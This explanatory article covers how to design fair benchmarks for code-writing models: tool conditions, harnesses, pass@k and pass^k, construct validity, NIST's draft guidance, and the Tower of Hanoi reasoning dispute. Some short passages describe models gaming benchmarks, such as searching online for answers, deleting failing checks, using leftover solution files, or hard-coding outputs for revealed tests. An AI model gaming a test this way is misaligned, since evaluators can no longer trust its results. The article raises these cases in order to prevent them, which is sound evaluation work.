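# Designing fair benchmarks for code-writing models, with and without tools

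## What a coding benchmark measures and what counts as a tool

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems with an automatic way to grade the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare language models that write code and to track how the models change between releases. Grading usually involves running the model's program and checking what it prints or does.

Coding benchmarks test models in one of two ways. In a single-pass test, the model writes its whole program in one answer and cannot revise it after feedback. In a tool-assisted test, the model can act on something outside itself before it submits, by running a draft in an interpreter (a program that executes code), opening files or searching the web. A score means little unless the reader knows which kind of test produced it, because a model can fail nearly every problem in a single-pass test and solve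 nearly every one with tools. This happened with the 80 short problems in *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which are set in deliberately obscure programming languages.

### The parts of a benchmark

A task statement describes each problem. The harness is the software that gives the model this statement, carries out the model's tool calls and collects its answer, called the submission. A grader then runs the submission on hidden tests, whose inputs and expected outputs the model never sees. The score is the share of problems solved.

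People use the word "harness" for more than one thing. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces it to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. The evaluation harness in machine learning descends from this and runs a whole benchmark from start to finish. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term for infrastructure that supplies the instructions and tools, runs the tasks and records every step. An agent harness is narrower, covering only the software around the model while it works. In the definition given by *When Agents Fail* (2026), the model proposes text or a tool call, the harness executes the proposal and feeds the result back, and the criteria for success lie outside the harness. The narrow sense is the useful one for a benchmark designer because it keeps the grader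 separate from the software that helps the model.

Even a single-pass test has a simple harness that sends a prompt and stores the reply. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats this as the limiting case of an agent, one that may call the model only once and takes no action in the outside world.

### One task, followed through both tests

One of the easy problems in EsoLang-Bench is titled "Count Vowels". Suppose it requires a program that reads a line of text and prints the number of vowels, and that the program must be written in Brainfuck, a language from 1993 with eight one-character commands. The commands move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read or print a character, and repeat a section of code.

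In Sharma and Chopra's single-pass test, the model gets one prompt containing an instruction to output only valid code, a reference guide to the language, and the problem's number, title and description, in that order. The model writes one program and cannot revise it. The harness runs the program on six inputs and compares each output with the expected output byte by byte. The model gets credit only if all six match.

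Suppose the program correctly counts the three vowels in "banana" and prints the cell that holds the count. Brainfuck prints a cell's value as a character, and character number 3 is an invisible control code. The digit "3" is character number 51. The program therefore fails every test even though it counts correctly, and the model never finds out why.

A model with an interpreter can easily fix the same mistake. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes a set-up in which the model starts with a working folder, a language reference and a short list of commands. The model uses `fetch` to get the task statement, saves a draft to a file and calls `run` with an input it makes up, because the prompt contains no sample tests. If it tries "banana", the run returns the invisible character. The model can then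 add 48 to the cell before printing, run the draft again and get "3".

A careful model would then test a harder input, such as a line with ten vowels. The corrected program prints a colon, which is character number 58, showing that two-digit counts need code of their own. When the model finds no more errors, it calls `submit`. The grader runs six hidden tests and reports the program's results without revealing the inputs or expected outputs. If the program fails, the model has two submissions left.

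Execution feedback is the output, error messages and test results that come back when code runs. Tests with and without this feedback use the same problem and pass mark, but the feedback gives the model a way to discover its own mistakes.

### Structured artefacts

The vowel counter is a structured artefact, meaning an output that is usable only if the whole of it obeys formal rules. An essay with a misspelt word is still usable, but one wrong symbol can break a program. In Brainfuck, the five symbols `,[.,]` make a complete program that copies its input to its output. Without the last bracket, the interpreter rejects the program before executing any commands. If a full stop replaces the second comma, the program runs but prints the first character of its input for ever.

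Small errors can also ruin output in other formats. A circuit description in a hardware language such as Verilog specifies components and the connections between them, and connecting one wire to the wrong input can make an adder produce wrong sums even if every other line is right. A standard parser will reject an entire configuration file written in JSON, a common format for settings, if a comma is missing. Sharma and colleagues mention proprietary configuration files and companies' in-house languages as formats that coding agents encounter at work but that public code seldom contains. A complete list of moves for a sliding puzzle is fragile for a different reason, which is that each move starts from the position left by the previous one. If the third move is illegal, the remaining two hundred are meaningless, even if they would have been sensible from the intended position.

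Some errors do no harm. Brainfuck ignores every character except its eight commands, so a stray letter changes nothing, while a stray plus sign changes a number. It helps to know how much error a format tolerates before attributing a high failure rate to a lack of skill.

### HumanEval and the move to agents

Researchers used to grade generated code mostly by comparing its text with a reference solution. This works badly for code, because a program with one bracket missing is almost identical to the right answer but won't run. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) reports that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of text overlap.

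Their alternative was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The model receives the opening line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. A grader then runs the code against an average of 7.7 tests per problem, in a sandbox that keeps harmful programs from doing damage. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already held solutions to many existing ones. Codex, the model they had trained on code, solved 28.8% of the problems with a single answer each, while GPT-3 solved none.

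Others had graded code by running it before, but HumanEval made it standard to take a single answer from the model and check it by execution. Chen and colleagues wrote, however, that real programming often involves trying several approaches and going through rounds of bug fixing. They approximated this process by sampling many answers from the model and keeping one that passed the tests.

HumanEval had too few tests to catch some incorrect code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has far more tests, and single-answer pass rates fell by up to 19.3%. By then designers were also building benchmarks around larger tasks, including SWE-bench, whose problems come from real bug reports. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes Claude Code and Codex (a 2025 product that shares its name with the 2021 model) as harnesses that give a model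 access to files, a shell for typing commands, and web search. Working programmers in 2026 ordinarily use models that run the code they write.

HumanEval is now mainly of historical interest. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, Kadam (2026) counts it among the saturated benchmarks, which nearly every model passes. He describes HumanEval+ as a legacy anchor, good for comparison with earlier work, but probably contaminated, meaning that its problems or their solutions have ended up in training data. In his own experiments, almost every technique meant to improve code quality lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that did best with a single answer, one technique by nearly ten points. On programming contests held after the models' training had ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the statistical margin. The techniques may have disturbed answers that the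 models partly remembered. In any case, the losses seem to come more from the benchmark than from the techniques, which is a reason to use HumanEval+ with caution.

### Pass@k and pass^k

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so benchmarks often collect several attempts per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for a test of simulated customer service. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the estimates are

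pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The benchmark's figure is the average over all its problems.

If three of five attempts at the vowel task pass, the attempts form ten possible pairs: three in which both pass, one in which both fail, and six that are mixed. Pass@2 is therefore 9/10 and pass^2 is 3/10. For k = 1 the two measures are always equal, here at 3/5. Estimating pass@2 directly from the success rate of 0.6, as 1 − 0.4², gives 0.84, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. They drew 200 answers per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

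As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall, so the choice between them depends on what the score should measure. Yao and colleagues consider pass@k suited to tasks such as coding, where tests can identify the attempt that worked, and pass^k suited to work where every attempt reaches a customer. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on one attempt, but only about 25% on all of eight attempts. A high pass@k is useful to a user only if the user can recognise the good program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the program.

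Both formulas also assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that this requires earlier attempts to leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Tool-assisted tests easily violate this condition. For example, if the first attempt's notes are still in the folder when the second begins, the second is not a fresh trial.

### Where tools begin

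In a benchmark, a tool is something outside the model that it can act on and get a result from before it submits its answer. Interpreters, shells, folders of files and search engines are all tools. In unaided generation, the model writes its whole answer without running code, looking anything up or receiving feedback. Most set-ups are clearly either tool use or unaided generation, but benchmark designers have to decide how to classify a few common practices.

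Private reasoning still counts as unaided generation. A model that traces the vowel counter cell by cell before answering is simulating the interpreter itself, and no outside program will correct it if it loses track of a cell. But if a provider's service lets the model run code during its reasoning, that is a tool call, and the final answer alone may not reveal it.

Documentation in the prompt does not count as a tool, because the text is complete before the model starts and the model cannot query it for more. It does change what the benchmark measures, since without a reference guide the score depends partly on the model's recall of the language. If the same guide is in a folder the model can search, it counts as a tool, because finding the right page is then part of the task.

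When a model generates several answers per problem, whether the system counts as tool-assisted depends on how one answer is selected. Chen and colleagues had a further-trained version of Codex that solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one answer per problem. They then drew a hundred answers per problem. Picking the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability raised the figure to 44.5%, and picking one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%. The first method uses only the model's own probabilities, so it remains unaided, though it takes much more compute. The second method selects an answer by executing the code, so a harness that uses it is a tool-assisted system, even though the model writes each draft in a single pass and never receives the test results.

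Grammar-restricted decoding is the hardest case to classify. As the model writes, the software that picks each next symbol blocks any that the language's grammar forbids. The model takes no action and receives no message, so this does not strictly meet the definition of a tool. Kadam's classification gives it its own stage, separate from help in the prompt and from loops that revise finished code. For Brainfuck, a grammar could guarantee matching brackets but not a correct vowel count. If a benchmark is partly meant to test whether a model can produce valid code in an unfamiliar language, the restriction does that part for the model. It is therefore sensible to treat it as outside help and keep its results separate from those of unaided generation.

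The grader runs the submitted program, much as an interpreter would, but it is not a tool as long as it returns nothing to the model while the model can still change its answer. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, prevents such feedback because its harness collects the files after the agent has exited, and grading takes place where the agent cannot reach it. If a model may try again after a failed submission, the grader is supplying execution feedback, and the amount matters. Sharma and colleagues' three submissions reveal little. In one of Sharma and Chopra's variants, however, the harness returned the input, expected output and actual output for all six tests after each failed attempt, for up to five rounds, and the same six tests decided the score. The tests were therefore no longer hidden after the first failure, and a program that merely recognised the six inputs and printed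 stored answers could in principle have passed.

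## Deciding what the score will be used for

Before choosing between a single-pass and a tool-assisted test, a designer should write down the claim the score must support. "Model A can program in Brainfuck" is too vague. A manager may want to know whether a coding agent will deliver working programs, while a researcher choosing a model to build on wants to know whether A is better than B. Someone else may be studying whether the model can keep track of memory cells in its own reasoning. A safety team may want to know the most a determined user could get the model to do. A program that counts vowels correctly but also prints an invisible character is useless to a customer, yet it is good evidence that the model knows how to count vowels.

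The claim also has to name its subject precisely. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the subject of a capability claim partly by its operational context, which includes the settings, the tools and the limit on queries or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On this view, "Model A solves 60% of the problems" is incomplete, and adding the context, as in "Model A, with a Brainfuck interpreter and three submissions, solves 60% of the problems", lets someone else check the claim.

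### What NIST asks evaluators to document

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also starts from the purpose of the test. On January 30, 2026, it released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for technical staff who test language models and agents. The practices cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

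*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under NIST's draft, evaluators should record how they will use the measurements and which capability they want to assess. For each benchmark, they should also record what it measures and whether that is the goal itself or only a proxy. HumanEval, for instance, directly measures the writing of short Python functions but is a proxy for usefulness in a company's large codebase. The objective also affects which results matter. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's remark that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", whereas other evaluations might report an average.

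The evaluation protocol is the set of procedures that produces the results. The Princeton comment lists the draft's principles for designing one: comparability, external validity (whether results carry over to real use), cost control, and performance optimisation (adjusting the set-up to bring out what the model can do). These principles conflict over tools. Comparability is easiest with a simple set-up that every model can share, external validity calls for whatever tools the users have, and performance optimisation means giving the model all the help available. A designer can resolve the conflict only by going back to the objective. Smith adds that NIST treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice, because a model may find the answers online.

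NIST took comments on the draft until March 31 and appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in ten jurisdictions, already builds on the draft. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST has since released a separate draft, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. That draft also begins with the organisation's objectives, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights.

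### Construct validity

Nobody can measure programming ability directly, as they can height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a matter of degree, based on how far a score supports claims about the construct.

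A team of 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% had any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, and code generation made up just 5.7% of the sample, so these figures are a rough guide to coding benchmarks. They still suggest that a designer can't assume a published benchmark is valid.

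A test can fail by including difficulty unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed required specific output formats, which can be hard for models to produce. A model that reasons correctly but misplaces a comma in a JSON file gets no credit for its reasoning. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can tell a formatting error from a failure at the task.

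A test can also miss part of the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

A ban on tools can cause both failures. If the target is the ability to devise an algorithm, the vowel counter's wrong character code is irrelevant, yet the program scores zero, the same as one from a model that can't devise a way to count vowels. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which the next section covers, is largely about this first kind of failure. If the target is everyday programming, the ban excludes running a draft, choosing inputs that might break it and interpreting error messages. But if the claim is that a model can write exact Brainfuck without help, getting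 the character code right is a fair part of the test.

Tools add difficulty unrelated to writing code, because the model has to operate the harness. If it never calls `submit`, it gets no credit for a correct program in its folder. That is fair if the score is meant to measure how well the model works as an agent, but not if it is meant to measure how well the model writes Brainfuck.

Tools can also do the work that a benchmark is meant to test. If a task asks for a Brainfuck program, a model with a Python interpreter can write a Python program that generates it. That is fine for a customer who only wants a working file, but a researcher learns very little about whether the model can write Brainfuck directly.

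In the worst case, the model skips the task altogether. The International Network's examples are searching online for benchmark answers, removing failing checks and finding solution files left in the test environment. To prevent this, NIST advises designers to close such loopholes, put clear rules in the prompt and standardise what agents may use on each benchmark.

There is also a statistical check. Tests of the same construct should give scores that rise and fall together across models, which is called convergent validity. They should track tests of other abilities less closely, which is called discriminant validity. The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which the score of model i on test j is

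x_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

Here θ_i is the model's ability, λ_j is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything else that affects the score. A designer could give ten models the same problems with and without an interpreter. If the models rank in much the same order both times, one ability may explain both sets of scores. If the orders differ, the two tests measure partly different things, and averaging their scores would be a mistake. This comparison fails when nearly every model scores zero on one test, because those scores vary too little to show any relationship.

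### Four uses of a score

A tool condition specifies everything a model may use in a test: tools, feedback, internet access, number of submissions and budget. The right condition depends on what the score will be used for.

If the score will be used to predict useful work, the test should copy the conditions of that work as closely as practical. For a company whose programmers use a coding agent, the test should use the same agent with its interpreter and files, and a realistic time limit. A single-pass score would probably understate what the agent can do, and would greatly understate it on problems like those in EsoLang-Bench.

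An average success rate doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Researchers at Princeton University point out that an agent with a 70% success rate may fail on the same tasks every time or on different ones each time. A manager can avoid assigning the agent tasks it always fails, but can't plan around unpredictable failures. In the group's study of 14 leading models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks. They recommend running each task several times, and note that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the output but inadequate when the agent works alone. For an agent that works alone, pass^k is a better guide than pass@k because it measures how often all k attempts succeed, rather than at least one.

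If the score will be used to compare underlying models, every model needs to be tested under the same conditions. If model A runs in its developer's polished agent and model B runs in a simple script, a ten-point gap could come from the models or from the software. The designer can remove tools from both or run both in the same harness.

The International Network says scoring must always be the same for every model but is less strict about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score. The designer has to choose between comparing models under identical instructions and comparing them under instructions that suit each one. Both are reasonable. The problems also need to be the right difficulty. If every model scores close to zero without tools, the test is a poor way to compare them, however carefully the designer has controlled it.

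If the score will be used to study the model's own reasoning, the benchmark should test unaided generation, with any code execution inside the provider's service switched off. For example, a researcher may want to know how many Brainfuck commands a model can trace before it loses track of a cell. The model has to work without tools because an interpreter would do the tracing for it.

A failure can still have several causes. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to test background knowledge and format skills separately when the benchmark isn't meant to measure them. The researcher could first ask the model what each command does, then have it copy out a long program exactly, and then ask it to trace programs of increasing length. If the model copies 500 commands perfectly but makes mistakes after tracing 200, the length of the text probably isn't the cause.

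A score used in a risk assessment should estimate the most that a capable and determined user could achieve with the model. Such a user would ignore a benchmark's ban on tools, so the evaluator should supply the tools that this user could supply, along with a large budget and several attempts. Pass@k usually suits this purpose better than pass^k.

Evaluators usually also have to improve the instructions over repeated runs. The International Network warns against doing this on the problems that produce the final score, a common mistake that can inflate the result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring with two to five problems, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the final test. A benchmark of 80 problems might be split into 3, 57 and 20. But with only 20 final problems, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it would make sense to keep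 more for the final test when the set is this small.

In a risk assessment, internet access makes the test more realistic, because a real attacker would have it, but the model might use it to find published solutions. Keeping the problems private makes this less likely without removing internet access. Whatever the set-up, the result shows only what the evaluators got the model to do. Someone with more time might get it to do more, so a low score without tools is weak evidence that a model is safe.

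### The case for tests without tools

The most obvious argument for testing models without tools is that it costs less. If a prompt and its language guide take 3,000 tokens, a model in a single-pass test reads those tokens once per problem. An agent that makes 20 calls, each rereading a record that averages 15,000 tokens, reads 300,000. Long private reasoning and discounts for repeated text can narrow the cost gap, but a small university group may be able to afford hundreds of single-pass attempts per problem and only a few agent runs. Running more attempts and more problems reduces statistical error.

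An unaided test also has fewer parts that can break. The designer still needs a sandbox for the grader, but does not need to choose a shell, set time limits for tool calls or clear out files from earlier attempts. The International Network leaves agent tests out of its guide partly because the sandbox and the software around the agent raise extra methodological problems. In an unaided test, the model also cannot edit the tests or find solution files.

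Tests without tools are easier for other people to repeat because they involve less software around the model. A group that stores the prompts, settings and grader can give the same single-pass test to next year's models, while commercial agents change from month to month. But the International Network warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that more reasoning effort generally improves performance. Evaluators therefore have to record the provider and the effort setting even when the model has no tools.

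The strongest argument for an unaided test is that some products work this way. An editor that suggests the next few lines as a programmer types has no time to test them. A service may turn a customer's question into a database query and run the first query it gets. Bean and colleagues give writing a correct query from a plain-language question as an example of a complete real-world task. Sometimes there is nowhere safe to test the output, as with a configuration file for a machine already in service. In these cases a single-pass test is realistic, and giving the model an interpreter would overstate what customers will get.

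Unaided skill may also help a model that has tools, because a better first draft needs fewer repairs, but a designer should check this before using an unaided score to predict an agent's performance. An unaided test is worth running alongside others because it is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but these advantages don't make it a test of useful work in a setting where everyone uses tools.

### When running code changes the question

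Conversely, a test with tools can end up measuring only programming. For example, a model with an interpreter can write a short search program to count the ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another (there are 92). If the problem was meant to test mathematical reasoning, the interpreter has turned it into a routine coding task.

In a July 2026 blog post, *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, Wu makes a related argument about science benchmarks. The post discusses a task that asked agents to model photosynthesis and the opening of pores in a leaf. Wu argues that the hard part is knowing which equations apply, so if the prompt supplies every equation and constant, today's agents will just implement them and the task will no longer test scientific judgement.

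But withholding details can make a task unfair. When Wu's own coding agent tried other choices that a plant scientist could defend, some of them failed the grader badly. Wu therefore distinguishes a hard task, which takes effort even for a competent expert, from a valid one, which an expert who reasons correctly can pass. Wu fixed the task by naming the family of leaf models that the grader expected. The agent still had to find the equations and constants, and it kept its internet access.

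This is one person's account of one task, and Wu never proposes a ban on running code. It does suggest that designers have to choose the prompt and the tools together. Once a model can run code, turning a complete specification into a program may take little skill, so the difficulty has to come from something the prompt omits but an expert could work out. For the queens problem, the designer could require a proof instead of a number. If the claim is about how well the model calculates in its own reasoning, the designer can keep the original question and remove the interpreter.

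The table below gives a starting condition for each use. It has two rows for useful work because only some products can run code.

| Intended use | Tool condition | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting work in a product that runs code | The tools, feedback, internet access and budget that users will have | Whether the agent succeeds repeatedly on the same task |
| Predicting work in a product that answers once | Unaided and single-pass, with the product's own prompt and settings | Whether the product really uses the first answer |
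| Comparing underlying models | One condition for all models, either unaided or in a shared simple harness | Whether the problems are neither too hard nor too easy to separate the models |
| Studying a model's own reasoning | Unaided, with code execution inside the provider's service switched off | Whether format or missing knowledge could explain the failures |
| Estimating the most a model could do | All the tools a capable user could supply, a large budget and several attempts | Whether the evaluators tuned the set-up on separate problems |

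## How a test without tools can fail a model that has the right method

In a single-pass test, a model with a correct method can lose all credit because of one slip. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). A single-pass score combines the two, and it depends more on execution as the answer gets longer.

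Researchers have argued about this mostly over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of N disks on the first peg, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the pile to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player moves the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg, then moves the largest to the third peg and the N − 1 disks back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

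The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi is short. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg in the same circular direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

### Four ways to get a wrong answer from a right method

The simplest reason a model with the right method can fail is that small errors accumulate. A model that writes out the Tower of Hanoi solution for ten disks must list 1,023 moves, and it could name the wrong disk or peg in any of them. If the grader requires a perfect list, one wrong move gives the whole answer a score of zero.

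The model also has to keep track of a state that its answer doesn't show. The entry `[1, 0, 2]` moves disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2 but leaves out where the other nine disks are. To choose the next move, the model has to work that out from the starting position and every move since. Brainfuck is difficult for the same reason, since the text of a program doesn't show what number each memory cell will hold when a command runs. A model can write the positions down in its reasoning, but every note takes up space and adds another chance for error. *LEAD* (2026) describes tests on Hanoi and a similar puzzle in which the model has to write the resulting position after every move. This gives the model a record to work from and lets the grader distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move that the model applied wrongly.

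Because the model can't run its code, it also misses mistakes like the one in the vowel counter. It can reread its answer, but only with the same understanding of the rules that produced the error.

Finally, the answer may exceed the provider's cap on tokens in a reply, and reasoning often counts towards that cap. At about ten tokens a move, the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks needs some 330,000 tokens. A model with a limit of 64,000 cannot write out every move, even if it has the right method.

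### How quickly small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then gets all M steps right with probability p^M. The table applies this formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
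| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.001% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 4% |

A model that gets 999 moves in 1,000 right would do very well on most benchmarks, yet it solves ten disks only about one time in three and almost never solves twelve. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

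For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 moves at p = 0.99, 693 at p = 0.999 and 6,931 at p = 0.9999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model make ten times as many moves, but this adds only about three disks because each disk doubles the number of moves. A chart of accuracy against the number of disks will therefore show a sharp fall even if the model is equally reliable on every move.

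### Where the formula goes wrong

Real models break all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

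The models also became less accurate in later turns. To find out why, the team rewrote the record of earlier turns so that either all the answers were correct or a chosen share were wrong. Smaller models lost accuracy by turn 100 even with a perfect record, so length alone caused some of the decline. Wrong answers in the record also lowered accuracy, even in the largest models. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

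Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single reply. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 at a success rate of 80% or more, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. That error rate may not carry over to Hanoi, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the one before. These 2025 models are also well behind current ones, but the differences among their results show how much execution can vary when every model has the same plan.

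Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the independent-error formula fits poorly, in their case on repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out which earlier tokens matter. They argue that small inaccuracies in it build up together over a long task, and that the model makes a mistake once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

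accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. Suppose this curve and p^M both pass through 50% at 100 steps. At 50 steps p^M gives 71% and the new curve gives 94%, while at 200 steps they give 25% and 16%. Accuracy on the new curve stays high for longer and then falls more steeply, which could easily look like a sudden loss of ability although the noise rate never changes. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and three models, but it failed completely in one case.

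The formula's remaining assumption is that errors are never corrected. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that breaks Hanoi into single steps and has several model calls vote on each one. It completed more than a million moves without a mistake. One long answer with an error rate of even one in 100,000 moves would almost certainly fail at that length. The formula therefore shows how length turns a tiny error rate into near-certain failure, but it is unreliable for working out a model's error rate from its score.

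### Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published the best-known test of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They wanted to know whether models that write long reasoning before they answer can really reason or mostly repeat patterns from their training data. Existing mathematics benchmarks couldn't settle this, because the models might have seen the problems before. The team therefore chose four puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time without changing the rules.

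One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must swap places by sliding and jumping. In Blocks World, the model restacks lettered blocks into a given order. In River Crossing, several actors, each with an agent, must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 against its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens and had no tools. The team also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and used a simulator to play through the moves. An answer counted only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but it didn't have to be the shortest solution.

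On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and every model scored zero beyond a certain size. On Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason beyond a certain complexity.

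Apple's team then put an algorithm in the prompt, so in principle the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed. Sinha and colleagues take results like these as evidence that the models had the right plan but failed to execute it, because they followed it correctly for many moves. Apple's team considers carrying out logical steps to be part of reasoning. The two groups agree on much of what happened, and disagree about whether a model that knows a procedure but can't follow it for a thousand steps in a row has failed to reason. A benchmark designer has to decide whether the score should measure only knowledge of the procedure or also the ability to carry it out.

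When a model is given the pseudocode, failing at Checker Jumping is weaker evidence that it can't follow instructions than failing at Hanoi. The Hanoi pseudocode sets out the solution directly, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search that tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows the search by hand still has to find the solution, and may have to work through far more positions than the 24 moves in the shortest solution for four checkers of each colour.

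Apple's team also tested whether random errors caused the failures. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the team made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely one. It still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, and slightly earlier on Hanoi, where it solved no eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% when it chose partly at random. This is good evidence that random token choice didn't cause the collapse, but it doesn't rule out the build-up of inaccuracies that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which can happen without random choice.

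### Lawsen's reply and its mistakes

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, attributed most of the failures to the design of the experiments. Lawsen, the human author, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus model as a co-author under the name "C. Opus".

Their main objection was that the answers didn't fit within the token limit. They estimated that the number of tokens grew with the square of the number of moves, which put the limit at seven or eight disks, just where the models Apple tested began to fail. This estimate was wrong because the final answer lists each move once, so its length grows in proportion to the number of moves. Lawsen's corrected version uses a proportional count. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks and o3-mini's 100,000 are enough for 13. Lawsen also accepts in the corrected version that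 the models began to fail with fewer disks than these limits allow.

Apple's data support the same conclusion. With ten disks, the models typically made their first illegal move after about 100 moves, a tenth of the way through. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless removed all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks in a revised version. Even 12 disks may be too many, because their prompt told the model to include the complete list of moves whenever it considered a solution in its reasoning. Listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, so a model that drafted the list once and then submitted it would need about 82,000.

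The objection about River Crossing was correct. Apple's team had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, and the models scored zero for not solving it. Apple's revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The team also points out, fairly, that most of the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes just 11 crossings.

In one example with only two actor-agent pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet incorrectly rejected several legal moves as rule violations. It then submitted a plan whose third crossing left one actor with the other's agent, though its answer stated that the plan broke no rules. A simulator would have caught the error immediately.

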